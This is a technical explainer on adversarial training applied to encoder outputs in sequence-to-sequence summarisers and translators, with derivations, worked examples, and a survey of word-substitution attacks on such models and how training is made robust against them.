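# Adversarial training on encoder outputs in sequence-to-sequence text generation

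## Encoder-decoder models and adversarial training

Adversarial training on encoder outputs is a method for training language models that turn one text into another, such as summarisers and translators. Many of these models have an encoder, which converts the source text into a matrix of numbers, and a decoder, which writes the output text from that matrix. During training, the method slightly changes the matrix in a direction that makes the correct output less likely, then adjusts the model's weights to make that output more likely despite the change. Gupta, Varimalla and colleagues (2025) applied the method to news summarisation in *AdvSumm*, aiming to stop models from guessing people's nationality from their names and to make summaries of political news less slanted.

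### From source sentence to output sentence

When an English-to-French translator is given the source sentence "The cat sleeps.", a tokeniser first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The result might be four tokens, "The", "cat", "sleeps" and the full stop. The model then looks up each token's word embedding, a vector with *d* entries, where *d* is typically several hundred to a few thousand. At this stage "cat" has the same embedding in every sentence.

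The four vectors then pass through a stack of encoder layers. In each layer, an operation called self-attention mixes information from all the other vectors into each vector, and a small neural network transforms the result. The mixing runs in both directions, so the vector for "cat" takes in information from "sleeps" as well as from "The". The last layer outputs four vectors, each representing its token in context. Stacked as rows, they form the encoder output *H*, an *n* × *d* matrix with one row per source token. Here *n* is 4; for a news article it may be several hundred. Gupta and colleagues call *H* an "embedding", although it is the encoder's output, not the word embeddings at its input.

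The decoder writes the translation from left to right and reads *H* through cross-attention. Each position in the output supplies a query vector, and each row of *H* supplies a key and a value. The decoder compares the query with every key, converts the results into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. For a single attention "head" of width $d_h$, the calculation is

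$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(XW_q)(HW_k)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)HW_v,$$

where *X* holds the decoder's own vectors and the three *W* matrices are learned weights. When the next word should be "chat", for instance, much of the weight may fall on the row for "cat". The decoder's final layer then gives a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The system picks one, appends it to the output and repeats the process until it picks a marker that ends the text.

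In the standard design, everything the decoder gets from the source text passes through *H*. Because *H* is continuous, one can add a small amount, such as 0.01, to any of its entries, which is not possible with discrete words such as "cat".

### Which encoder-decoder models are in use

Most of today's large language models are decoder-only, meaning they have no separate encoder. They treat the source and the output as one sequence and predict each token from those before it. *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (2026) traces the dominance of this design to the release of GPT-3. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), encoder-decoders keep an advantage in some structured tasks where input and output are clearly separate.

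Google returned to the design in July 2025 by converting its decoder-only Gemma 2 models into encoder-decoders. Its announcement, *T5Gemma*, lists summarisation, translation and question answering among the tasks that suit them. In December, *T5Gemma 2* (Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version that also accepts images. It comes in three sizes, with about 370 million, 1.7 billion and 7 billion parameters excluding the image encoder (Google's *T5Gemma 2* announcement). Its decoder attends to its own earlier tokens and to the rows of *H* in a single operation, computing keys and values from its own matrix joined to *H*. *H* is still a separate matrix, so a change to it would still reach the decoder.

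The model seems to handle long inputs well. After pretraining, its largest version scored 81.7 on a test with 32,000-token inputs, while the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model that Zhang and colleagues adapted it from scored 66.8. The comparison somewhat favors the newer model because it has far more parameters in total.

Speed is another reason to choose an encoder-decoder, because the encoder runs only once per source text. Microsoft's *Introducing Mu language model* (2025) describes a 330-million-parameter encoder-decoder that turns typed requests into changes to Windows settings. On one Qualcomm chip, it decoded 4.7 times as fast as a decoder-only model of similar size and produced its first token about 47% sooner.

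In *Omnilingual MT*, Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) built an encoder-decoder that translates from 1,600 languages into 250, and a related decoder-only model that can translate into more languages. Researchers also still use older encoder-decoders such as T5. *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026) tests both T5 and T5Gemma 2 on turning knowledge graphs, which store facts as linked entries, into sentences.

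Some recent models fit the definition of an encoder-decoder only loosely. According to Hugging Face's *DiffusionGemma* (2026) documentation, DiffusionGemma's encoder stores the prompt as a cache of keys and values. The decoder reads that cache through cross-attention but works on a whole block of tokens at once. A method that perturbs a single matrix *H* would have to be adapted somewhat for this model.

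### Training on reference texts and scoring the output

A translator or summariser learns from pairs of source texts and reference outputs, usually written by people. The standard procedure is teacher forcing: at each position, the decoder receives the earlier tokens of the *reference*, whatever it would have written itself, and predicts the next one. The cross-entropy loss measures how badly it does. For a reference of *T* tokens,

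$$L(\theta, H, y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, H),$$

where θ stands for the model's weights, $y_t$ for the reference token at position *t*, and $y_{<t}$ for the reference tokens before it. If the model gives the four tokens of "Le chat dort." probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, the loss is about 1.13 (ignoring the end marker). More than half of that comes from the hesitation over "chat". Implementations often divide the sum by the number of tokens.

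Teacher forcing doesn't train the decoder to recover from its own mistakes. In *Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Conditional Text Generation*, Lee, Lee and Hwang (2020) blame this well-known problem, called exposure bias, for poor text on unfamiliar inputs. But teacher forcing is convenient for adversarial training because the model can compute the loss at all positions in one pass, without choosing any words. Backpropagation, the usual algorithm for computing gradients in neural networks, then shows how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each entry of *H*.

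Some versions of adversarial training use a second kind of loss, which compares the model with itself. It rests on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution *q* departs from another, *p*:

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The divergence between the model's prediction from the original representation, *p*, and its prediction from the perturbed one, *q*, is zero when the two are equal and increases as they become more different. Penalizing this divergence encourages the model to make the same prediction from both representations. This penalty is a consistency loss, and it doesn't require reference text.

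Researchers mostly judge finished outputs by counting words shared with a reference text. ROUGE, the usual score for summaries, measures this overlap; the variant ROUGE-1 counts single words. BLEU, the usual score for translations, measures how many of the output's short word sequences also occur in a reference translation, and penalises outputs that are too short. Papers commonly report both on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is better.

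Neither score measures meaning directly. The sentence "The mayor never resigned on Monday" contains every word of the reference "The mayor resigned on Monday" and gets a ROUGE-1 score of about 91, although it means the opposite. Alastruey and colleagues argue that BLEU also fails to capture whether a translation conveys the right meaning.

### The min-max objective

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to raise a model's loss sharply. The idea comes from image recognition, where the change can be too slight for a person to notice. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), one image classifier mislabelled 89.4% of adversarial images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

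Adversarial training exposes the model to these changes while it learns. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the procedure its standard form as a problem within a problem. Write *z* for whatever continuous representation receives the change: the pixels of an image, the word embeddings of a sentence, or the encoder output *H*. The objective is then

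$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, z + \delta, y)\right].$$

The inner problem, on the right, is to find the perturbation δ within radius ε that raises the loss most. The outer problem is to find weights θ that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the training pairs. In practice, each training step first searches for a damaging δ with the weights fixed, then updates the weights as in ordinary training, but with the perturbed representation in place of the original.

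The radius means little without the norm used to measure δ. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute value of any entry, so bounding it limits each entry separately. The L2 norm of a vector is its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The Frobenius norm is the same calculation over all the entries of a matrix. The same perturbation can have very different sizes under these norms. If every entry of a 4-by-768 matrix changes by 0.01, the L-infinity norm of the change is 0.01 and the Frobenius norm is about 0.55. With 500 rows, the L-infinity norm is still 0.01, but the Frobenius norm is about 6.2.

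Exact solutions to the inner problem are out of reach for neural networks of any size, so training relies on approximations. The cheapest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced. It computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every entry by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_z L).$$

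This would be the best choice under an L-infinity limit if the loss were linear in *z*, but the loss is not linear. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that the method is designed for speed rather than to produce the best attack. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time. If a step leaves the allowed region, PGD moves the result back to the nearest point inside it.

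PGD isn't guaranteed to find the worst δ either, but Mądry and colleagues found it surprisingly dependable on images. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. Classifiers trained against PGD kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits under the strongest attacks the team tried, but only 46% on small colour photographs. The team tested only image classifiers, so their results don't show how well a few gradient steps explore the space around a text encoder's output.

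### From word embeddings to encoder outputs

These methods were hard to apply to text because words are discrete and can't be changed by tiny amounts. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, perturbed the word embeddings instead. They took one gradient step of fixed L2 length and trained the classifier to still predict the correct label. A variant, virtual adversarial training, uses the KL divergence between predictions with and without the perturbation, so it can learn from unlabelled text. On a set of film reviews, the variant cut the error rate from 7.39% to 5.91%. Random noise of comparable size helped less than any of the adversarial versions. In many dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to the gradient, so it barely affects the loss.

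A perturbed embedding corresponds to no actual word, and an attacker who can only type text presumably cannot access the embedding layer. Miyato and colleagues therefore presented their method only as regularisation, to help a model generalise to new texts, and did not claim that it defends against attacks. The same reservation applies to perturbations of *H*, which are even further removed from anything a user can type.

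Translation researchers applied the idea in several ways. *Towards Robust Neural Machine Translation* (2018) altered the source sentence, then trained the encoder to produce nearly the same representations for both versions and a second network to tell them apart. According to *Masked Adversarial Generation for Neural Machine Translation* (2021), Sato and colleagues brought virtual adversarial training to translation in 2019. Lee and colleagues perturbed the decoder's hidden states, but used the results as examples of wrong outputs for the model to reject. In *Manifold Adversarial Augmentation for Neural Machine Translation* (2021), Chen, Fan and colleagues moved the perturbation from the word embeddings to randomly chosen hidden layers and reported better translations.

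Gupta and colleagues perturbed the encoder's final output, *H*, and changed the goal from better translations to less biased summaries. They fine-tuned two encoder-decoder models: BART-large, which learned by reconstructing corrupted text, and Flan-T5-base, a version of T5 further trained on instructions. They left decoder-only models to future work because their method needs a separate encoder output to perturb.

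## Attacks on words and the obstacle of discrete text

One way to make a summariser robust would be to train it on the word changes that damage its summaries most. Those changes are hard to find because text is discrete. An attacker can adjust an image's pixels slightly along the gradient, but in a text the gradient at one word's embedding almost never points exactly at another word's.

### Where a gradient step lands

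Backpropagation can compute how a small change in the embedding of "cat" would affect the loss, but an attacker who types text can only choose among the embeddings of existing words.

Suppose embeddings had two entries instead of several hundred, the embedding of "cat" was (1.0, 1.0), and the gradient of the loss there was (0.6, 0.8). A step of length 0.1 along the gradient leads to (1.06, 1.08), which is not the embedding of any word. The nearest word is still "cat", so rounding to the nearest word undoes the step. With the words in the table below, rounding undoes any step along the gradient shorter than about 0.21. A step of length 0.5 reaches (1.3, 1.4), which rounds to "kitten".

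Instead of stepping and rounding, the attacker can score each word in the table. For a small change, the loss rises by roughly the dot product of the change and the gradient:

$$L(w') - L(w) \approx \big(e(w') - e(w)\big)^{\top} \nabla_{e(w)} L,$$

where *e(w)* is the embedding of word *w*.

| Replacement for "cat" | Embedding | Change | Estimated rise in loss | Cosine with gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
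| kitten | (1.3, 1.3) | (0.3, 0.3) | 0.42 | 0.99 |
| lion | (1.1, 1.9) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| dog | (1.6, 0.7) | (0.6, −0.3) | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| tax | (2.5, 3.0) | (1.5, 2.0) | 2.50 | 1.00 |

The estimate assumes that the loss keeps rising at the same rate all the way to the new word, so it is least reliable for distant words such as "tax". The cosine in the last column ignores distance and measures only how closely the change follows the direction of the gradient. "Kitten" has a higher cosine than "lion" but a lower dot product. "Tax" scores highest on both measures, even though "The tax sleeps" means something completely different from the original sentence. The gradient carries no information about meaning, so an attack needs another way to rule out such words.

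Real embeddings make rounding harder still, because in hundreds of dimensions even the nearest word can be far away. *Seq2Sick* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2018) tested an attack that optimised the vectors freely and rounded them to words only at the end. The attack was meant to force chosen keywords into summaries of sentences from Gigaword, a collection of news texts, but it failed on all 100 sentences tested.

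### How many substitutions there are

Trying every substitution is not an option either. If an attacker may swap exactly *k* words in a document of *n* words, with a vocabulary of *V* words, the number of candidate texts is

$$\binom{n}{k}(V-1)^k.$$

For a 500-word article and a vocabulary of 50,000, swapping one word gives about 25 million candidates, and swapping three gives about 2.6 × 10²¹. Allowing only ten plausible replacements per word cuts the counts to 5,000 and about 21 billion. A single swap is then easy to search, but the count still grows rapidly with the number of swaps, *k*. Changing 35 words of a 700-word article allows roughly 10⁹⁴ combinations.

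The linear estimate helps most with single swaps. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Michel, Li and colleagues, 2019) scores every replacement word at every position with one gradient computation and one matrix multiplication. For several swaps, it follows earlier work and searches greedily, fixing the best swap before looking for the next. This search can miss pairs of words that do damage only together.

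### Projecting back to real words

Seq2Sick searches all positions at once and returns to real words after every step. With $x_i$ for the embedding of the *i*-th source word and $\delta_i$ for its change, it solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; L_{\text{att}}(x+\delta) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i} \|\delta_i\|_2 + \lambda_2 \sum_{i} \min_{w} \|x_i + \delta_i - e(w)\|_2,$$

under the condition that every $x_i + \delta_i$ is the embedding of an actual word. The attack loss $L_{\text{att}}$ is low when the output is what the attacker wants, which is why the attacker minimises it.

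The second term, a group lasso, limits the number of changed words. At each step, it shortens each word's change by a fixed amount, or sets the change to zero if it is already shorter than that. If the amount is 0.1, a change of length 0.5 becomes 0.4 and a change of length 0.08 becomes zero. An ordinary squared penalty would shrink all the changes but leave nearly all of them above zero, so most words would be replaced. The third term pulls the solution towards regions where words exist, so that the projection doesn't have to move it far.

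Cheng and colleagues tested the attack on summarisers and translators built from LSTMs, an older type of neural network. On Gigaword, they changed every word of the summary in 86% of cases by swapping an average of 2.17 input words. They could force one chosen keyword into 99.8% of summaries but three keywords into only 43%, and forcing three took nearly nine swaps in sentences of about 30 words. The success rate for one keyword was 17% lower on a Transformer, the architecture of BART and T5.

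Many of the altered sentences no longer mean what the originals did. For example, the attack changed "north korea is entering" to "north detectives is apprehended" to get "police arrest" into one summary. Cheng and colleagues checked meaning with a sentiment classifier, and its label changed for only 2.2% of sentences. This is weak evidence because sentiment can stay the same when meaning changes, as when a sentence about food shortages is altered to name different people.

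*TransFool* (Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard, 2023) also alternates gradient steps with projection, but it attacks Transformer translators and measures word similarity with a separate language model's embeddings. It adds that model's loss to the objective to keep the altered sentence fluent. Repeated projection can make the search loop, so the algorithm accepts a projected sentence only if it is new. On five of six combinations of model and language pair, TransFool at least halved the BLEU score of more than 60% of sentences; on the sixth, the figure was 57.5%.

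### Choosing candidates before ranking them

Other attacks start from a short list of plausible words and use the gradient only to choose among them. An early example is AdvGen, a method for translation introduced in *Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs* (Cheng, Jiang and Macherey, 2019). It picks source positions at random, uses a language model to find the ten most likely words at each, and chooses the one whose embedding change has the highest cosine similarity with the gradient. In the example above, such a list would probably leave out "tax", and AdvGen would then choose "kitten".

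Chen, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Robustness of Summarization Systems with Dual Augmentation*, adapted this idea to summarisation. Their attack, SummAttacker, works in three steps:

1. It finds the source token that receives the highest cross-attention weight at any point while the decoder writes the summary, and attacks the word containing that token. It skips names of people and places, to avoid changing facts.
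2. It feeds the source text to BART and takes the ten likeliest predictions for that word, leaving out antonyms and very common words such as "the". If the word consists of several tokens, it ranks combinations of predicted tokens by how natural they are.
3. It chooses the candidate $w'$ that maximises

$$\cos\big(e(w') - e(w),\; -\nabla_{e(w)} \log p(y \mid x)\big),$$

where *x* is the source text and *y* the reference summary. The minus sign points the change towards a lower probability for the reference, which is the same as a higher loss.

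*Precisely the Point* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses nearly the same ranking in AdvSwap, which makes altered texts for training. AdvSwap differs mainly in how it chooses words. For summarisation, it targets the tokens with the largest gradients instead of those with the most attention. It picks replacements near the original word in the embedding space, while SummAttacker uses a language model with the surrounding sentence as context. AdvSwap also replaces all the chosen tokens using a single gradient computation, so it does not account for how one swap changes the effect of another.

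A word's neighbours in the embedding space often fit the sentence badly. In one example from Wu and colleagues, a child "struck by a girl holding a wand" becomes "strike girls holding a Wand". They judge that such swaps mostly preserve meaning, and a reader can guess the original, but the English is unnatural.

Recent attacks still depend on short lists of candidate words and limits on how far the text may change. *PivotAttack* (2026) takes its candidates from the nearest words in an embedding space built to keep synonyms together and antonyms apart. *SEP-Attack* (2026) swaps words until the text exceeds the permitted distance from the original, then restores the original words where the swaps contributed least.

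### Why queries cost more for generators

The attacks above that rank words by gradient need access to the weights of the target model or a similar one. A black-box attacker can only submit texts and observe the results. *destroR* (2025) lists TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms, among the standard black-box methods for attacking classifiers.

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) describes a typical procedure. The attack masks each word in turn and records how much the classifier's score for the correct label falls. It then tries replacements for the words whose masking lowered the score most, until the label changes. The attack used an average of 213 queries for news items of about 43 words, 454 for film reviews and 1,558 for articles of about 885 words. TextFooler used 4,403 for those long articles. Newer methods use fewer queries. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency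 with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) reports averages from about 50 for short film reviews to 319 for business reviews.

Each query to a classifier takes one pass through the network, but a summariser must run its decoder again for every token of the summary. Gupta and colleagues call repeated querying infeasible for text generation for this reason. In one of their experiments, the summariser writes up to 142 tokens and keeps six partial summaries at each step. An attack with 454 queries could therefore require more than 64,000 decoding steps per article, and repeating it for all 203,577 training articles would require about 92 million summaries.

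The computation required is manageable for a one-off test. WSLS, a black-box attack on translation models, made an average of 1,423 queries per English sentence when attacking translation into French. Sadrizadeh and colleagues measured its running time at 1,905 seconds on a powerful graphics processor. A version of TransFool took 43 seconds and 27 queries, because it computed gradients on a different translation model and queried the target only to check whether the attack had worked.

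Training on altered words doesn't require such queries, however, because with teacher forcing an attacker can compute the loss and its gradient without generating any text. Cheng and colleagues report that creating altered sentences with AdvGen adds no more than 20% to training time. Michel and colleagues report that training took less than twice as long as usual when they swapped three words per sentence. Gupta and colleagues' objection is therefore a good reason to avoid query-based attacks, but it doesn't rule out gradient-guided word swaps.

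### When an attack counts as valid

Michel and colleagues propose that a valid attack on a generator must preserve the meaning of the source and destroy the meaning of the output. They argue that a changed output alone does not prove a fault, because a good translator should produce a different translation if someone changes "he's very adversarial" to "he's very friendly".

To measure this, they compare the altered source $\hat{x}$ with the original *x*, giving a similarity $s_{\text{src}}$ between 0 and 1. They also compute $d_{\text{tgt}}$, the relative fall in the output's similarity to the reference, which they set to zero if the output doesn't get worse. An attack succeeds if

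$$s_{\text{src}}(x, \hat{x}) + d_{\text{tgt}} > 1,$$

meaning that the output has lost more of its meaning than the source has. In one case, three typos in a French sentence left the source similarity at 0.81 but cut the translation's score by 84%, for a total of 1.65.

Their preferred similarity score is chrF, which counts shared sequences of characters. It correlated better with human ratings than BLEU did (0.59 against 0.42 for French and 0.50 against 0.36 for English), though these correlations are still only moderate. When one attack changed the translation "This was in July 1969" to "This is. in 1969", the chrF score did not fall.

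By this standard, many attacks fail. Michel and colleagues tested attacks on a French-English Transformer, making three swaps per sentence. Unrestricted swaps averaged about 0.98, swaps with neighbouring words 0.96, and letter swaps within words 1.09. Only letter swaps consistently averaged above 1 across models and languages. However, a character-based score favours typos, which change few characters, over synonyms, which may share none with the original word.

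### The damage to summarisers

Wu and colleagues tested BART with a slower attack than AdvSwap. The attack measures the importance of each source word by deleting each in turn and recording how much the model's score for the reference falls. It then goes through the words from most to least important, trying each word's ten nearest neighbours in the embedding space as replacements. BART generates a new output for every candidate, and the attack keeps a swap if the output's BLEU score drops. The total edit distance may not exceed 30.

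On 2,000 articles from XSum, a set of BBC news stories with one-sentence summaries, the attack lowered BART's ROUGE-L from 35.96 to 32.83, a relative drop of about 9%. ROUGE-L measures word overlap using the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The score on FactCC, an automatic check of whether the source supports the summary, fell from 16.74 to 14.18, a larger relative drop of about 15%.

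Some of that damage may be legitimate, because some swaps seem to have changed the facts. A classifier that checked whether the altered sentences agreed with the originals scored them 83.6 out of 100. In one story about a plane crash, the attack changed "aeroplane" to "aeroplanes" and "injuries" to "accident". BART then wrote that two aeroplanes had crashed and that one had landed on its roof. The altered text supports the plural, but nothing in it supports the landing on the roof.

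Chen and colleagues let SummAttacker change at most 1% of the tokens in Gigaword inputs, which average 70 words, so it could change only one word. On CNN/DailyMail, whose articles average 700 words, the limit was 5%, or about 35 words. Even models trained with methods meant to improve generalisation or robustness scored lower under attack. The ROUGE-1 score of SSTIA, which trains the decoder on blended versions of the reference text, fell by 4.01 points on Gigaword. R3F, which adds random noise during training, lost an average of 7.33 ROUGE points on CNN/DailyMail. Chen and colleagues conclude that summarisers of short texts are more vulnerable, perhaps because each word matters more.

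Three PhD students rated 100 original and 100 altered texts on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Dataset | Version | Meaning | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaword | Original | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Gigaword | Altered | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| CNN/DailyMail | Original | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| CNN/DailyMail | Altered | 4.0 | 4.2 |

The drops are small, and the students agreed moderately well in their ratings. But the originals also received scores, so the students seem to have judged whether each text made sense, not whether the two texts in a pair meant the same thing. Automatic comparison of each pair gave similarities of 0.96 and 0.94, where 1 means identical. High values are unsurprising when at least 95% of the tokens are unchanged.

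One of Chen and colleagues' examples shows why the distinction matters. SummAttacker replaced "wildfire" with "bonfire" in a story about Sun Valley, a ski resort in Idaho. The SSTIA model then generated text about a "bonfire" approaching a "california ski resort". The word "bonfire" is faithful to the altered source, but "california" is an error the model introduced.

### What continuous vectors offer and what they give up

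A method that perturbs vectors and never converts them back to words avoids most of these difficulties. Backpropagation gives the exact gradient at the current vector, and the method can take a step of any size along it. The linear estimate becomes arbitrarily accurate as the step shrinks, whereas it is doubtful for a jump from "cat" to "tax". The method can also change every row of *H* at once, so it needs no candidate lists, greedy search or projection onto a vocabulary.

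The drawback is that nobody can read the perturbed encoder output, *H* + δ. Readers can compare "wildfire" with "bonfire" and decide whether the summary should have changed, but there may be no source text that the encoder would turn into *H* + δ. The first half of Michel and colleagues' criterion, that the source keeps its meaning, therefore can't be tested directly. Gupta and colleagues rely on the radius ε to keep the perturbed representation close to the original meaning, but ε only limits the distance between vectors, and a short distance doesn't guarantee a small change in meaning.

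## The training step at the encoder output

AdvSumm adds no layers or weights to a summariser. What Gupta and colleagues call the Perturber is a short calculation between the encoder and the decoder, and it runs only during fine-tuning. For an article *x* with reference summary *y*, one training step goes as follows:

1. The encoder reads the article and outputs *H*.
2. The decoder predicts each token of *y* from *H* with teacher forcing, which gives the loss *L*(θ, *H*, *y*).
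3. Backpropagation computes the gradient of that loss with respect to *H*. The result, *G*, is a matrix of the same shape as *H*.
4. Every entry of *H* moves by ε in the direction that raises the loss, giving *H′* = *H* + ε · sign(*G*).
5. The decoder predicts the same tokens again, this time from *H′*.
6. Backpropagation computes the gradient of the new loss for all the weights, and the optimiser updates the encoder and the decoder together.

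Thanks to teacher forcing, the decoder writes no summary at any point. In pseudocode:

```
for each batch of articles and references:
    H      = encoder(articles)
    H_copy = a copy of H, disconnected from the encoder
    loss_1 = cross_entropy(decoder(H_copy, references), references)
    G      = gradient of loss_1 with respect to H_copy
    delta  = epsilon * sign(G) * source_mask     # constant from here on
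    loss_2 = cross_entropy(decoder(H + delta, references), references)
    grads  = gradient of loss_2 with respect to all weights
    update encoder and decoder using grads
```

The disconnected copy stops the first backward pass at *H*, so finding δ requires no backpropagation through the encoder. The second decoder pass must use the original *H*, because with the copy the encoder would receive no gradient and would not be trained.

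Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, can weaken the attack. By default, it switches off different parts of the decoder on each pass, so δ is computed for a slightly different network from the one that receives it. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), whose *FreeLB* method perturbs word embeddings, recommend keeping the same parts switched off throughout the step. In AdvSumm, the problem affects only the decoder, because both decoder passes use the same *H*.

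### Why the step uses only the sign

For a small δ, the linear estimate that guides word swaps also works for *H*:

$$L(H+\delta) \approx L(H) + \sum_{i,j} G_{ij}\,\delta_{ij}.$$

Each entry of δ has its own term in the sum and, under an L-infinity limit, its own bound. The best choice is therefore to move every entry the full distance ε in the direction of its gradient, $\delta_{ij} = \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(G_{ij})$. The predicted rise in loss is

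$$\varepsilon \sum_{i,j} |G_{ij}|.$$

The sum covers the whole matrix, so tiny gradients add up. For a 512-token input to Flan-T5-base, *H* has 512 × 768 = 393,216 entries. If their gradients averaged 0.0001 in absolute value, a step of 0.01 would raise the loss by about 0.39.

A much smaller case can be worked through by hand. Suppose the source is a single token with the vector *h* = (0.8, 0.6), and the decoder chooses between two output tokens. It computes a score *s* = *w* · *h* with weights *w* = (2, −1), and gives the correct token the probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−s</sup>).

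The score is 1.0, the probability 0.731 and the loss 0.313. The gradient of the loss with respect to *h* is −(1 − 0.731) × (2, −1), or about (−0.538, 0.269). A step of 0.1 along the signs of the gradient lowers the first entry and raises the second, giving *h′* = (0.7, 0.7). The predicted rise in loss is 0.1 × (0.538 + 0.269) = 0.081. The score actually falls to 0.7 and the probability to 0.668, which increases the loss to 0.403, a slightly larger rise of 0.090.

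| ε | Perturbed vector | Predicted rise | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | (0.79, 0.61) | 0.0081 | 0.0082 |
| 0.1 | (0.70, 0.70) | 0.081 | 0.090 |
| 1 | (−0.20, 1.60) | 0.81 | 1.81 |

At 0.01, the value AdvSumm uses, the estimate is almost exact in this example. At 1 it is less than half the true figure.

### How the gradient reaches H

The decoder in the example reads *h* directly, but a real decoder reads *H* through cross-attention, and it does so in every layer. In the original Transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for translation, the decoder has six layers with eight attention heads each. Every head computes its own keys *K* = *HW<sub>k</sub>* and values *V* = *HW<sub>v</sub>*, so the gradient returns to *H* by 96 routes, two for each head. Backpropagation adds them up:

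$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial H} = \sum_{\text{layers, heads}} \left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial V}W_v^{\top} + \frac{\partial L}{\partial K}W_k^{\top}\right).$$

The value term covers changes to the content the decoder takes from the encoder output, and the key term covers changes to its attention weights. For example, when the decoder predicts "chat", a perturbation can alter the content it takes from the row for "cat" or shift some of its attention to the row for "sleeps".

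Both terms depend on the attention weights. Let $a_{ij}$ be the weight that output position *i* places on source row *j*, $v_j$ the value of that row, $o_i$ the weighted average of all the values, and $g_i$ the gradient of the loss with respect to $o_i$. Position *i* then contributes $a_{ij}\,g_i$ to the gradient for $v_j$. The gradient for the attention score, before the softmax, is

$$a_{ij}\; g_i \cdot (v_j - o_i).$$

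More attention to row *j* thus raises the loss if that row's value is more harmful than the current average. If a row already has all the attention, $v_j$ equals $o_i$ and the key term is zero, which is why the one-token example has no key term.

A row that the decoder almost ignores gets a gradient close to zero through both terms. FGSM still moves each of its entries by ε, because the sign discards the size of the gradient. *FRSUM* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022), an earlier method for summarisers, avoids this. It also perturbs *H*, but it divides the gradient by its overall length instead of taking signs, so most of the perturbation falls on the rows that affect the loss most. Because it was designed to stop factual errors, it uses only the gradient for a single name or number in the reference summary.

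### Why padding needs a mask

Models train on batches of texts, and all the texts in a batch must have the same length. If one article has 1,000 tokens and another has 600, the shorter one gets 400 padding tokens, each with its own row in *H*.

The decoder has to ignore the padding rows. The standard technique is to replace their attention scores with minus infinity, or a very large negative number, before the softmax, which then gives them weights of exactly zero. The code in *Relational inductive biases on attention mechanisms* (2025) uses minus one billion to hide later tokens, and the same method works for padding. Both gradient terms contain the attention weight as a factor, so the gradient and its sign are also zero. A correct attention mask is therefore enough to keep δ at zero on padding.

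Without the mask, taking the sign of the gradient would move a padding row by the full ε in every entry even if its attention weight were only 0.0001, and part of training would go toward making the model robust to changes in meaningless rows. Multiplying δ by the mask, as in the pseudocode, prevents this with little computation. This step becomes necessary when the search starts from random noise, because the noise also lands on padding. Noise there doesn't affect the output, but it uses up part of the radius if the limit applies to the Frobenius norm of the whole matrix. In the 600-token article, 40% of the squared norm would be wasted on average.

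Reference summaries contain padding as well. In its instructions for training T5, Hugging Face replaces padding labels with −100 so that the loss function skips them. If the loss included them, part of the perturbation would go towards making padding harder to predict.

### What the model learns when δ is constant

The perturbation δ depends on *H*, which depends on the encoder's weights, but the last step of training treats δ as a fixed matrix. The gradient for the encoder's weights is therefore the gradient of the loss at *H* + δ, passed back through the encoder. It accounts for how changing *H* would reduce the damage from this particular δ, but not for how changing *H* would change δ itself. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* points out that differentiating through FGSM would not help, because the derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined everywhere.

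Some theory supports this shortcut. Mądry and colleagues cite Danskin's theorem, which implies that if δ is the true worst case and the loss is smooth enough, the gradient with δ held constant gives a valid direction for lowering the worst-case loss. They acknowledge that their image classifiers don't meet these conditions, because the networks aren't smooth everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in their experiments. The theorem supports AdvSumm less directly, because its single step is a cruder approximation than theirs.

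In the two-dimensional example, the gradient for *h* at the perturbed vector is (−0.664, 0.332), which points the same way as at the unperturbed vector but is 23% longer. The encoder therefore gets a stronger push towards the correct answer. In a real decoder, the gradient's direction would usually change as well.

With a learning rate of 0.1, an ordinary update changes the decoder's weights *w* to (2.022, −0.984), and an adversarial update changes them to (2.023, −0.977). An FGSM step lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum starts at 3, rises to 3.005 after the ordinary update and stays at 3 after the adversarial one. Both updates make the correct token more likely, but only the ordinary one makes the decoder more sensitive to changes in *h*.

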